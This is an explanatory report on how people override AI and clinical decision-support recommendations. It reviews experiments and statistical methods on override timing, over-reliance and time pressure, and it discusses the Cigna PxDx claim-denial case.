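Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and others, in which participants answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. Bansal and others suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because they encouraged over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this accounted for very little of the loss. Nearly all of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions. The remedy would then be to help people see which answers are doubtful, rather than to lower their trust in the AI overall.

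They also re-analysed an experiment by Fogliato and others, in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Participants who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than those who saw the AI's first, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Schoeffer and colleagues noticed something similar in an image-classification experiment by Tejeda and others, where deciding first brought the acceptance rate closer to the AI's accuracy but made the final decisions less accurate. Asking people to decide first may therefore make them follow the AI about as often as they should without helping them choose when to follow it.

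The size of the discrimination loss depends on a demanding standard. Guo and colleagues estimated the ideal score by treating every outcome in each dataset as predictable from the case. Some of those outcomes were surely unpredictable, so part of the measured loss was unavoidable. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with a less demanding standard, which groups similar cases and uses the best choice learned for each group.

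## What does the timing of an override reveal?

Most override logs contain the time of each choice as well as the choice itself. How well these times indicate care depends on exactly what was timed. A doctor who accepts advice after a second may still have read it, and a minute's delay before a rejection doesn't necessarily mean the doctor was thinking about the advice.

### Latency, stage and detection delay

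Override latency is the time between the display of a recommendation and its override. The stage of an override is the point in the person's work at which it happens. Suppose hospital software recommends halving a drug dose. A doctor could override the recommendation by closing the message unread, by reading it but keeping a dose they had already chosen, by rejecting it after checking the patient's kidney results, or by accepting the lower dose and restoring the original one that evening. Closing the message unread and keeping an earlier decision could each take two seconds, so latency alone doesn't identify the stage.

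Other log entries can help show whether a doctor checked a recommendation. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked what primary care providers did after opening 616 alerts that had not interrupted their work. They went straight to the patient's record after 33.8% of the alerts: 28.1% of those that only gave information and 54.8% of those that recommended a medication. When they did not go straight to the record, the alert stayed on display for a median of 15 seconds. Opening the record is better evidence of checking than a long latency, although a doctor who knows the patient well may not need to open it.

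Overrides are easy to miss when they come after the user has first accepted the recommendation. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 382 medication alerts from the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul. The log recorded 200 as overridden and 182 as accepted. The patients' charts showed that many doctors had dropped an order after an alert and later entered the same order again. When the researchers counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override, the number of overrides rose to 355. At least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances were therefore late overrides. The researchers chose alerts that doctors often override, so the proportion is probably lower for other alerts.

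Detection delay is the time from the start of an error to the person's intervention. It applies to continuing processes, in which a person lets a system run until something looks wrong. Suppose an automatic pump starts giving a patient too much insulin at 2:00, the patient's blood sugar visibly drops at 2:30, and a nurse stops the pump at 2:40. The detection delay is 40 minutes, but the nurse had nothing to notice for the first 30. An average delay also leaves out errors that nobody noticed and interventions when nothing was wrong, so a nurse who stopped the pump at every small fluctuation could have a short average delay.

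The delay also depends on how quickly the signs of trouble build up. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of models of how people behave in traffic, describes a test on real near-misses in which a model with a fixed reaction time braked later than the human drivers did. It favours models in which the response depends on how fast the conflict develops. A supervisor's average delay may therefore get longer because failures are developing more slowly, rather than because the supervisor is paying less attention.

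### What the person sees first

The order in which people see advice and evidence limits when they can override the advice. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person and gave them advice from an AI system that was right for 92.5% of the pairs. In the standard arrangement, the advice appeared beside the faces, so participants could reject it at any point, even before looking at the faces. In one alternative, participants saw the advice only after recording an answer that contradicted it, so any override had to come after their own assessment.

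Participants in that alternative were less likely to follow the advice, which reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. In another version, participants could request the advice with a keypress, and they followed it more often when they had requested it, possibly because people ask when they are unsure. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the standard arrangement and any of the alternatives.

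The order of the advice and the person's own answer also affects how long a decision takes. In one condition of *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people without a time limit took 60 seconds per question when the advice came first and 95 seconds when it came after their own answer. They may have spent the extra 35 seconds on their first answer, before they saw the advice.

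Researchers also have to choose when to start timing a response. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict outcomes such as whether a student would pass a course. Some participants saw only an AI's prediction, and timing started when it appeared. Others also saw an explanation that appeared word by word, and timing started only after the last word. A quarter of the words came after a 250-millisecond pause and the rest without one, so a 100-word explanation would have taken about six seconds to appear, which the response time left out. Someone who decided halfway through the text could answer as soon as the buttons appeared, and the short response time would make them seem hasty.

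### Why average latency misleads

Suppose ten people would all override a certain wrong recommendation if they had enough time. The fastest needs 4 seconds, the next needs 6, and so on up to 22, so their average latency is 13 seconds. If the recommendation takes effect automatically after 10 seconds, only the people who need 4, 6, 8 and 10 seconds manage to override it, and the average latency falls to 7 seconds. The average falls because the deadline excludes the six slowest overrides, even though everyone examines the recommendation as before. A manager who sees the lower average might wrongly conclude that people now spot the problem almost twice as fast.

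Cumulative incidence avoids this mistake. It is the share of all recommendations that people have overridden by a given moment, and recommendations that nobody overrides stay in the denominator. In this example it is 40% at 10 seconds with or without the deadline, and without the deadline it rises to 100% at 22 seconds. If the deadline had made people work faster, they would have overridden more than 40% of the recommendations by 10 seconds. Experiments that impose deadlines can test whether people speed up.

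People accept many recommendations, and accepting one normally rules out overriding it. Statisticians therefore call acceptance a competing event. The next table shows what happens to 100 invented recommendations.

| Time since display | Overridden in this period | Accepted in this period | Still undecided | Cumulative incidence of overriding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 seconds | 10 | 60 | 30 | 10% |
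| 5 to 10 seconds | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20% |
| 10 to 20 seconds | 5 | 5 | 0 | 25% |

An analyst might use a standard survival method that treats each accepted case as if observation had stopped. The estimated chance of avoiding an override would then be 90/100 × 20/30 × 5/10, or 30%, which implies that people overrode 70% of the recommendations, when they actually overrode 25%. The 70% figure describes a hypothetical situation in which nobody can accept a recommendation.

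People overrode 10% of the recommendations in the first 5 seconds, a third of those still undecided at 5 seconds, and half of those still undecided at 10 seconds. People had already accepted the easy recommendations and the difficult ones remained, so the increase doesn't show that extra time makes people more likely to override.

If someone later checks which recommendations were wrong, separate curves for the wrong and correct recommendations give the catch rate and the false override rate at every moment. Suppose that 10 of the 100 recommendations were wrong, and that 6 of the first 10 overrides caught an error but only 1 of the last 15 did. The catch rate would be 60% at 5 seconds and 70% at 20 seconds, while the false override rate would rise from 4% to 20%. Nearly all the slow overrides would be mistakes, though they might look the most considered. The pattern could be reversed in another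 workplace, and the override times alone would not show which pattern was present.

### How one speed can have several causes

Psychologists often explain the timing of quick choices with evidence-accumulation models, such as the widely used drift-diffusion model. It treats a decision as a running total that moves between two boundaries, in this case "accept" and "override", until it reaches one of them. A starting point nearer to "accept" represents a bias towards acceptance. Each moment adds a little evidence and some random noise. The average movement per second is the drift rate, which is high when the evidence is clear or the person is good at reading it. A cautious person has boundaries that are further apart and so needs more evidence to decide. The total response time also includes "non-decision time", which is the time taken to see the screen and press a button.

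*Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks* (2014) gives the standard equation for the running total *x*, which in slightly different notation is:

d*x* = *v* d*t* + *σ* d*W*

Here *v* is the drift rate, *σ* is the amount of noise and *W* is a random walk. Let *b* be the distance between the boundaries and *s* the distance of the starting point from the "override" boundary. With *σ* set to 1, the chance of acceptance is:

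(1 − e^(−2*vs*)) ÷ (1 − e^(−2*vb*))

The table below applies the model to four invented people. For each person, the evidence points towards acceptance when the recommendation is correct and equally strongly towards overriding when it is wrong, so *v* changes sign but not size. Each of the other three people differs from the first in only one respect.

| | Start (*s*) | Drift rate (*v*) | Distance between boundaries (*b*) | Average time to accept | Correct recommendations accepted | Catch rate |
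|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased and cautious | 2.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 seconds | 88% | 88% |
| Biased towards acceptance | 3.4 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 second | 99% | 45% |
| Better evidence | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 second | over 99% | over 99% |
| Less cautious | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 second | 74% | 74% |

The last three people all take one second on average to accept a recommendation, but their catch rates range from 45% to almost 100%. Under these assumptions, each person also accepts wrong recommendations as fast, on average, as correct ones. Reviewing a person's fastest acceptances would therefore be no better at finding mistakes than reviewing a random sample of that person's acceptances.

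Override time is more informative in this example. The person biased towards acceptance takes 4.2 seconds on average to override, because the total starts much further from the override boundary. The person with better evidence and the less cautious person each override as quickly as they accept. Slow overrides alongside fast acceptances may therefore indicate a starting bias, but the same pattern appears if overriding takes more clicks.

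A starting bias can be reasonable. If an AI is right 95% of the time, it makes sense to lean towards accepting its recommendation before looking at the case. The starting point works much like the criterion in signal detection theory, while a higher drift rate corresponds to greater sensitivity.

Speed and accuracy can lead to opposite conclusions about the same person. *What can evidence accumulation modelling tell us about human social cognition?* gives the example of two people doing a lexical decision task, judging whether strings of letters are words. One is more accurate but slower, and so seems better at the task when judged by accuracy but worse when judged by speed. A fitted model might show that both gather evidence equally well and that the slower one is just more cautious.

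Instructions can change how cautiously people decide. *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* estimated the distance between the boundaries at 1.29 when people were told to be fast and 1.63 when they were told to be accurate. In its model, evidence keeps accumulating after the choice and affects the person's confidence. That could explain why someone accepts a recommendation and reverses the decision moments later without learning anything new.

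*Automated decision aids* (2023) fitted a related model to decisions made with automated advice in a simulated air traffic control task, where participants had to detect conflicts between aircraft. Compared with people working unaided, participants were more accurate when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong. The fitted model suggested that they mostly treated an unreliable aid as an adviser. With a highly reliable aid, the advice itself acted as evidence and pushed the running total towards a response. This direct effect was related to how much participants trusted the aid. A quick acceptance could therefore reflect the aid's record of being right more than the aircraft on the screen.

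In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants agreed or disagreed with clinical advice from an AI or a human. The paper's model accumulated evidence for each response separately, and the first total to reach its threshold determined the choice. Evidence for agreeing built up faster than evidence for disagreeing on trials the researchers classed as congruent, and more slowly on incongruent trials. The source of the advice made no detectable difference to these rates. In the second experiment, the probability that evidence built up faster for AI advice than for human advice was 51%. The best-fitting version of the model for that experiment also allowed non-decision time to differ between agreeing and disagreeing, but a version without this difference fitted almost as well.

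These models suit experiments with many short decisions and two possible answers. They are much harder to apply to a doctor who overrides a few recommendations a week, or to a treatment plan that takes ten minutes to consider. In such cases several combinations of bias, drift and caution would fit the data about equally well.

### Do longer decisions lead to better reliance?

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) measured decision time and reliance together. Fifty-two online participants looked at simulated X-rays of creatures made of blocks and judged whether each had an invented bone disease, defined as showing at least two of the assigned symptoms. Each participant judged 40 cases alone, then the same cases in a different order with an AI's diagnosis, which was correct in 28 of them. People in pilot studies had not noticed that the cases were repeated.

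For the 24 participants in the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and the promised bonus was £1.50. The 28 in the high-stakes group believed the disease was life-threatening and they would start to lose a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%. Everyone received the full £4.50 in the end.

To study the effect of time, Johnson used only cases in which the participant's first answer had differed from the AI's. In the low-stakes group, longer decisions went with keeping one's own judgement, whether it was right or wrong:

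- When the first answer was right and the AI was wrong, each additional standard deviation of decision time multiplied the odds of keeping the right answer by 3.09.
- When the first answer was wrong and the AI was right, it multiplied the odds of switching to the right answer by 0.58.

The median participant in the low-stakes group kept 42% of right answers against wrong advice and corrected 61% of wrong answers after right advice. If those were the rates at an average speed, the effects above would mean that, when deciding one standard deviation more slowly, the participant would keep 69% of right answers but correct only 48% of wrong ones. Slower decisions therefore went with less over-reliance and more under-reliance.

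When stakes were high, slower decisions were no longer more likely than faster ones to keep a right answer. Multiplying the odds ratio of 3.09 by 0.32 for the high-stakes group gives almost exactly 1. The estimates for this group fit better with no relationship than with Johnson's description of participants deferring more and more to incorrect advice as decision time increased. The odds ratio for switching to correct advice moved from 0.58 to about 0.84, but the data were also compatible with no change.

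The high-stakes group spent longer on decisions with the AI than the low-stakes group did, but was no more accurate and accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses.

None of this shows that the time participants took caused their choices, because they decided for themselves how long to take. A difficult X-ray could both slow a person down and change which answer they preferred. Johnson's analysis accounted for switches being more common in some cases and among some participants, but the same X-ray may confuse one participant and seem obvious to another. Noticing a disagreement with the AI may also slow people down. If so, those who looked only at the AI's answer would be fast because they never noticed a disagreement.

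The first answers also came from a separate round, and no group judged the cases twice without the AI. Someone who judges an ambiguous image twice may give different answers even without advice, so some apparent switches to the AI's answer may have been ordinary inconsistency.

### Was there time to read the recommendation?

If someone responds faster than anyone could read a recommendation, that shows only that they didn't read all of it on that occasion. Hospital researchers use "dwell time" to mean how long an alert stays on the screen before someone closes it. McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues (2015), in *Alert dwell time*, calculated it for 25,965 drug-interaction alerts from three years of records. The median was 8 seconds, and the range was 1 to 4,913 seconds (about 82 minutes). The prescriber in the longest case had probably walked away or turned to other work, so a long dwell time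 doesn't prove that anyone was thinking about the alert.

Prescribers closed the ten most frequent alerts faster than alerts that had appeared only once. They may have recognised the messages or stopped reading them. Resident physicians, who are still in training, took longer than other prescribers.

*Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) examined 1.2 million alerts of other kinds at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. Staff closed 67% of the alerts for hospital inpatients in under three seconds, which is long enough to read some alerts but not others. At four words a second, a typical adult could read "Patient's eyes are dilated. Please offer sunglasses." in under two seconds, but would need more than six to read a 26-word warning about combining a blood thinner with an epidural. Patient safety alerts as a group stayed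 open for a median of 5.2 seconds.

A doctor who has seen the same warning many times may recognise it at a glance. Elias and colleagues could not rule out that staff had understood many of the alerts they closed quickly. When the health system introduced a new alert about high blood pressure, the median dwell time was 10 seconds for two months, then fell to 6 seconds and stayed there. Doctors may have spent less time on it because they had learned its contents or because they had begun to skip it.

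Dwell time also depends on what the software requires staff to do. For inpatient alerts, the median was 2.2 seconds when staff accepted the alert and 2.5 seconds when they cancelled it. It was 7.1 seconds when they had to type a reply or choose one from a menu. Requiring staff to give a reason for overriding will therefore make overrides slower, even if staff don't spend any longer thinking about them.

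When an alert doesn't interrupt anyone, how long it stays on display may have almost nothing to do with attention. *Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts* studied 11,428 such alerts about hospital prescriptions. They stayed on display for a median of three days, including all the time when no doctor was looking at the list.

### Claim reviews at Cigna

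Reviews were even shorter at Cigna, an American health insurer. Its PxDx system compares a medical test or procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which the company considers it acceptable. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that the system flagged mismatches and that company doctors then signed denials in batches. Internal records showed that over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing a batch of 50 denials took about 10 seconds.

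One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work. Spending one minute on each would have taken about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year.

Because the doctors signed in batches, the 1.2 seconds is the total time divided by the number of claims, not the time taken for any one decision. A doctor could have studied a few files closely, but would then have had even less time for the others. Kokje and colleagues excluded participants who averaged less than one second per pair of faces, which they considered unrealistically short. A medical file takes much longer to assess than two photographs, so if the records are accurate and include all the time doctors spent, the doctors cannot have properly reviewed most claims individually.

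The figure does not show how many denials were wrong. A simple matching rule might be correct in most cases, and ProPublica could not establish how many claims the system approved. Appeals would be a poor guide to the error rate, since Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One patient who appealed got his denial reversed by an outside reviewer, seven months after his blood test. Cigna said it was "incorrect" to describe the process as letting doctors reject claims without examining them, and said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings.

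Patients sued Cigna, and the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the proposed class action continue. According to Mondaq's *Federal court refuses to dismiss challenge*, the judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but gave the plaintiffs a chance to amend them. The judge allowed claims that Cigna had breached its duties as plan administrator, because the plan required a "medical director" to decide whether care was medically necessary. Courthouse News reported that claims of unfair competition could also go ahead. The surviving claims depend largely on whether a doctor really made the decisions, so the time spent on each decision may matter even if the denials were correct. The ruling did not settle the facts, since a judge considering a motion to dismiss generally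 assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true.

In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and denied that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims violated federal benefits law. Law360's page tracking the lawsuit, *Kisting-Leung et al v. Cigna Corp., et al*, links to a January 2026 article on healthcare AI cases to watch that year.

### Speed and choice together

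Speed is more useful when considered with the choice to accept or override, but each combination still has several possible explanations. The last column of the table lists evidence that could help distinguish them. "Fast" and "slow" should be relative to the length of the message and the number of clicks each response needs.

| Pattern | One explanation | Another explanation | Evidence that would help |
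|---|---|---|---|
| Fast acceptance | The person had already reached the same decision or saw at once that the recommendation was right | The person accepted it without reading it | A decision recorded before the advice appeared; responses to deliberately inserted errors |
| Slow acceptance | The person checked the recommendation and agreed with it | The person was doing something else, or was unsure and gave in | Records of which files the person opened; a confidence rating |
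| Fast override | The person recognised a familiar false alarm | The person dismisses every message of that kind | The catch rate for that kind of message |
| Slow override | The person checked the case and found an error | The case was hard and the person kept a wrong first answer, or the software demanded a written reason | A later check of the recommendation and its replacement; separate timing of the decision and the typing |

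## How does time pressure change overriding?

People in a hurry decide faster, but that could lead to more overrides or fewer. Researchers have reasons to expect any of three changes:

- People accept more recommendations, because accepting is quicker than working out an alternative. The catch rate and the false override rate both fall.
- People ignore the advice, because reading it takes time. They then depart from it wherever they would have disagreed anyway, so both rates usually rise.
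- People get worse at telling good advice from bad. The catch rate falls and the false override rate rises.

The table applies each prediction to an invented person making two-option decisions with an AI that is right 80% of the time.

| | Catch rate | False override rate | Override rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has enough time | 60% | 10% | 20% | 84% |
| Hurries and accepts more | 40% | 4% | 11% | 85% |
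| Hurries and ignores the advice more | 80% | 24% | 35% | 77% |
| Hurries and judges the advice less well | 40% | 15% | 20% | 76% |

If haste only makes the person worse at judging the advice, the override rate can stay at 20% while accuracy drops by eight points. The catch rate is 40% whether haste makes the person accept more advice or judge it less well, so an experiment that measures only over-reliance cannot distinguish the two effects. Accepting more advice slightly raises accuracy in this example, because per 100 recommendations the person lets four more errors through but makes about five fewer needless overrides.

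### Advice first, with a clock on the screen

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues measured over-reliance with and without timers in two online experiments. Participants played doctors prescribing medicine to aliens, each with its own symptoms and treatment rules. One alien had migraine, thirst, bloating, vomiting and brain fog. Under its rules, brain fog indicated low blood pressure, and tranquilizers treated the combination of migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure. Vitamins would also have worked, but they addressed fewer symptoms.

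The best medicine scored 1, a working but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so its accuracy was 0.70. Over-reliance meant choosing the AI's medicine when it was inferior or wrong. Some participants saw the advice with the puzzle, some saw it only after giving a first answer, some got a random mixture of formats, and some had no AI.

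Under time pressure, participants saw one countdown for the whole session and another for each alien, which started at a suggested 60 seconds. The per-alien countdown turned orange with 10 seconds left and red at zero, then continued into negative numbers. Participants who answered before seeing the advice had a suggested 20 seconds to revise. Participants could keep working after the suggested time ran out, so the per-alien countdown did not cut off any overrides.

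In the first experiment, 159 participants worked through four five-minute blocks, with timers in every other block. When the advice came first, over-reliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, which was not a significant difference. However, people who had already worked with a timer stayed fast in later untimed blocks, so the untimed blocks were a poor comparison.

In the second experiment, 316 participants each worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or without them. Over-reliance on advice shown first was 59% with timers and 41% without (p = 0.008). The timed figure was similar in the first experiment (56%), but the untimed figure was higher (51%), as one would expect if time pressure had carried over into the untimed work.

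| Second experiment, without timers → with timers | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Random mixture | 73% → 73% | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

With advice first, the catch rate fell from 59% to 41% under time pressure. Swaroop and colleagues did not report a false override rate, but their accuracy figures provide some indirect evidence. About 40% of recommendations were inferior or wrong, so with an 18-point rise in over-reliance, people accepted about seven more poor recommendations per 100 puzzles. If they would otherwise have found the best medicine each time, this would have lowered accuracy by 3.6 to 7.2 points. Accuracy fell by three points. Hurried participants may have made up some of the loss by accepting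 more of the AI's best recommendations, as the first prediction implies. Alternatively, many of the overrides made without timers may have led to another poor choice.

Some of the rise in over-reliance may also have been unrelated to the advice. Participants without an AI scored 15 points lower when they were timed, so timed participants with an AI may have chosen the same inferior medicine as the AI on their own more often. A one-stage design counts each such match as over-reliance.

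The extra acceptance may not have been a mistake, given the drop in unaided accuracy. Without timers, people working alone were nearly as accurate as the AI (66% against 70%), but with timers they were 19 points less accurate than the AI. Someone with calibrated reliance would follow the AI more often with timers, and so would accept more of its errors.

Hurrying also let participants treat more aliens. At the average speeds in the table, someone who saw the advice first could finish about 16 puzzles in 20 minutes without timers and 29 with them. Their total score would rise from about 12 to 22, but the number of inferior or wrong recommendations they accepted would also rise, from about three to seven. That might be acceptable when many people are waiting for routine decisions, but not when a single error could kill someone.

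Swaroop and colleagues split participants into halves by how much they over-relied on the AI. A person's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten, with or without timers. People who over-relied more also tended to answer faster. This doesn't establish that speed made them careless, since accepting the AI's answer takes less time than working one out.

Among hurried participants in the mixture group, those who over-relied more scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. Those who over-relied less were about equally accurate in both formats, and faster when the advice came first. This was an exploratory comparison, but it suggests an organisation could reserve the slower, answer-first format for difficult cases and the people who benefit from it.

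Anchoring could explain why haste increases acceptance when advice comes first. A person who anchors starts from the AI's answer and gradually adjusts away from it, so less time means less adjustment. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues tested this idea in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) by having online workers predict students' performance with an AI's help. With more time, the workers' predictions moved away from the AI's and closer to what they themselves knew. Workers with relevant knowledge were better at adjusting away from the AI's answer.

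If people anchor on the AI's recommendation, time pressure should lower both the catch rate and the false override rate, because people in a hurry stay closer to the recommendation whether it is right or wrong. Anchoring isn't necessarily irrational, however. *Deciding Fast and Slow* cites a model by Lieder and others in which people stop adjusting away from the anchor when greater accuracy is no longer worth the extra time.

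### Less time to look at the evidence

Some experiments limit how long people can examine a case but not how long they can take to answer. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system that was right for 92.3% of pairs, and then gave a final answer without seeing the faces again.

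Participants changed their answer for 17.7% of pairs after a two-second view and for 14.8% after a ten-second view. Hua and colleagues describe the higher rate as greater reliance on the system, but they also point out that people who make more mistakes have more answers to correct. The extra mistakes probably account for most of the increase. First answers were about 63% accurate after two seconds and 68% after ten, so people made about 15% more mistakes after the shorter view, compared with an increase of about 20% in changed answers.

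The system made only two errors in each time condition. On the pairs it got wrong, participants' accuracy fell after they saw the advice, by 44% with the two-second view and 31% with the ten-second view. The difference was not statistically significant, so there was no clear evidence that time pressure made people more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one.

The catch rate still fell, because it also counts errors that people had already made themselves. Averaged over first and final answers, accuracy on the system's errors dropped significantly as viewing time got shorter, and the relative drop was larger after advice. People therefore overrode fewer of the errors after two seconds than after ten.

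The false override rate probably rose slightly as well. Final accuracy across all pairs was 77.6% after two seconds and 79.8% after ten, so by the accuracy formula given earlier, the false override rate must have risen unless the catch rate fell by more than about 29 percentage points. These results fit the prediction that haste makes people worse at judging advice, though the changes are small and each condition had only two errors. An earlier version of the experiment, with an easier set of faces, showed the same pattern but no significant effects.

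Participants would have been much more accurate if they had accepted every recommendation. Even with ten seconds per pair, their final accuracy was more than 12 points below the system's, although Hua and colleagues had told them how accurate the system was.

The harm from time pressure can depend on whether advice comes before or after the inspection. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. Time pressure reduced performance both with and without an aid when the advice came before the inspection, but only without an aid when the advice came afterwards. In the face experiment, advice after a first answer raised accuracy by about 15 points with the two-second view and 12 points with the ten-second view. Late advice can repair some of the harm of a rushed inspection, but in Rieger and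 Manzey's experiments, people with an aid still mostly did worse than the aid alone.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

Nearly all these participants were amateurs at their task. By contrast, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 people who work with pathology samples, 25 of them pathologists. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown.

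In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) calculated that a person needed about seven seconds to enter an estimate, but pilot participants found that too short. They set the time limit at ten seconds, the average time of the fastest pilot participant. The software blurred the image and the AI's output after three quarters of that time. This restricted what participants could examine, but they could still answer after the countdown ended, and late answers counted.

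A normalised version of the weight of advice rose significantly, from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. This version divides the distance between a person's first and final estimates by the sum of that distance and the distance from the final estimate to the advice. As Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show the direction in which the person changed their estimate. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 30%, the AI says 50%, and the pathologist's final estimate is 20%. The ordinary weight of advice is −0.5, but the normalised version is 10 ÷ (10 + 30) = 0.25, which looks like moderate reliance.

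The measure therefore counts ordinary inconsistency between two estimates as reliance. Hurried estimates are probably less consistent, but no group repeated the task without the AI, so we can't tell how much less. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI also had more weight under time pressure (0.48 against 0.41), and the person's first estimate had less (0.50 against 0.57). But if hurried first estimates were noisier, they would predict the final ones less well even if the AI had no additional influence. The evidence that these professionals relied more on the AI under time pressure is therefore only suggestive.

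Time pressure did not increase the number of harmful changes. Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum percentage of tumour cells for one kind of DNA test. Pathologists changed a correct first estimate to an incorrect one after wrong advice in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown, and in the same number without it. Over both conditions, the AI's advice reduced the average size of the pathologists' errors, but it led to 38 harmful changes across the threshold and 29 helpful ones.

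In the harmful cases, the average error was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes such mistakes more severe. But each condition had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Time pressure may also have changed which advice the pathologists followed. They normally gave more weight to an AI estimate that was close to their own earlier one, even when both were wrong. The countdown appeared to weaken this tendency, though Rosbach and colleagues had expected the opposite. An expert in a hurry may have less time to compare the AI's answer with their own, and so be less inclined to favour advice that matches it.

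### Less time to weigh the advice

Limiting the time people have after advice appears can have the opposite effect to limiting the time they have to observe the problem beforehand. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the two separately. People worked on a spatial reasoning task or estimated how many items a display contained. They gave a first answer, saw an AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. They were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to make the final decision. The effect of the initial observation time depended on the task.

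In this two-stage design, keeping the first answer takes no further work, while switching means considering the advice and entering a new answer. A short time limit can therefore increase overrides. When the advice comes first, accepting it is usually the quickest way to finish, so a short limit can reduce overrides.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) gives some support to this account. Participants reported a belief, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise the belief by moving a slider. Those who took longer after seeing the recommendation were more likely to revise, and revised by more. Participants spent a median of only two seconds on the second decision when they already held an extreme belief, the AI confirmed it and they left the slider alone. A tight deadline would therefore probably prevent more revisions than decisions to keep the original belief. However, the extra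 time may not have caused the revisions, since moving a slider takes time.

When the advice came after a first answer, Swaroop and colleagues limited the time for both the first answer and the revision. Less time for the first answer could make people less sure of it and more willing to switch, while less time for the revision could make them keep their first answer. These effects may have partly cancelled out, which would help explain why over-reliance rose by only 8 points under time pressure in that format, compared with 18 points when the advice came first.

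### Overrides lost to the deadline

A strict deadline creates another difficulty, because the software must record something when time runs out. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave 45 novices five or ten seconds to search each X-ray for a gun or knife. Participants moved a small window over a greyed-out image to reveal what was underneath. For half the images, they had advice from an aid that was right 85% of the time.

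If a participant had not answered by the deadline, the experiment recorded the response as "no threat". Running out of time therefore counted as accepting advice that the bag was safe, or as overriding a warning. If the warning was a false alarm, the participant appeared to have caught an error without deciding anything. One person in the five-second group let the time run out whenever a bag contained no threat. A log of final responses would not distinguish that person from someone who was still searching at the deadline.

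Participants were 90.4% accurate when they had ten seconds and 83.7% accurate when they had five. Time pressure made them worse at telling dangerous bags from safe ones, lowering their sensitivity from 2.81 to 1.96. They also seemed more reluctant to report a threat, but some of that shift may have come from counting unanswered cases as "no threat".

Rieger and colleagues found no evidence that people depended more on the aid when they had less time. They contrast this with earlier experiments by Rice and others, in which much tighter time limits made people follow automation more. The aid in Rieger and colleagues' study was also less accurate than the participants, who were right 88.3% of the time without it, so following it more would have been unwise.

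These experiments may disagree partly because the AIs differed in how much more accurate they were than an unaided person. The alien-treatment AI was far more accurate than people working alone, so hurried people had good reason to rely on it, but they had little reason to rely on the luggage aid. This difference cannot fully explain the results, because the facial recognition system had the largest advantage, yet most of the extra switching under time pressure came from people making more mistakes to begin with.

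Measuring how many overrides a deadline cuts off requires a comparison group without one. Suppose that people with unlimited time override 60 of 100 wrong recommendations, 35 of them within ten seconds. Another group sees the same recommendations, which take effect automatically after ten seconds. The number of overrides in the second group could have several explanations:

- **35 overrides:** The deadline alone could account for the 25 missing overrides.
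- **50 overrides:** People worked faster or became readier to override, which made up for 15 of the 25 late overrides.
- **20 overrides:** The deadline accounts for 25 of the 40 missing overrides. The other 15 are missing because people examined the recommendations less closely or became readier to accept them.

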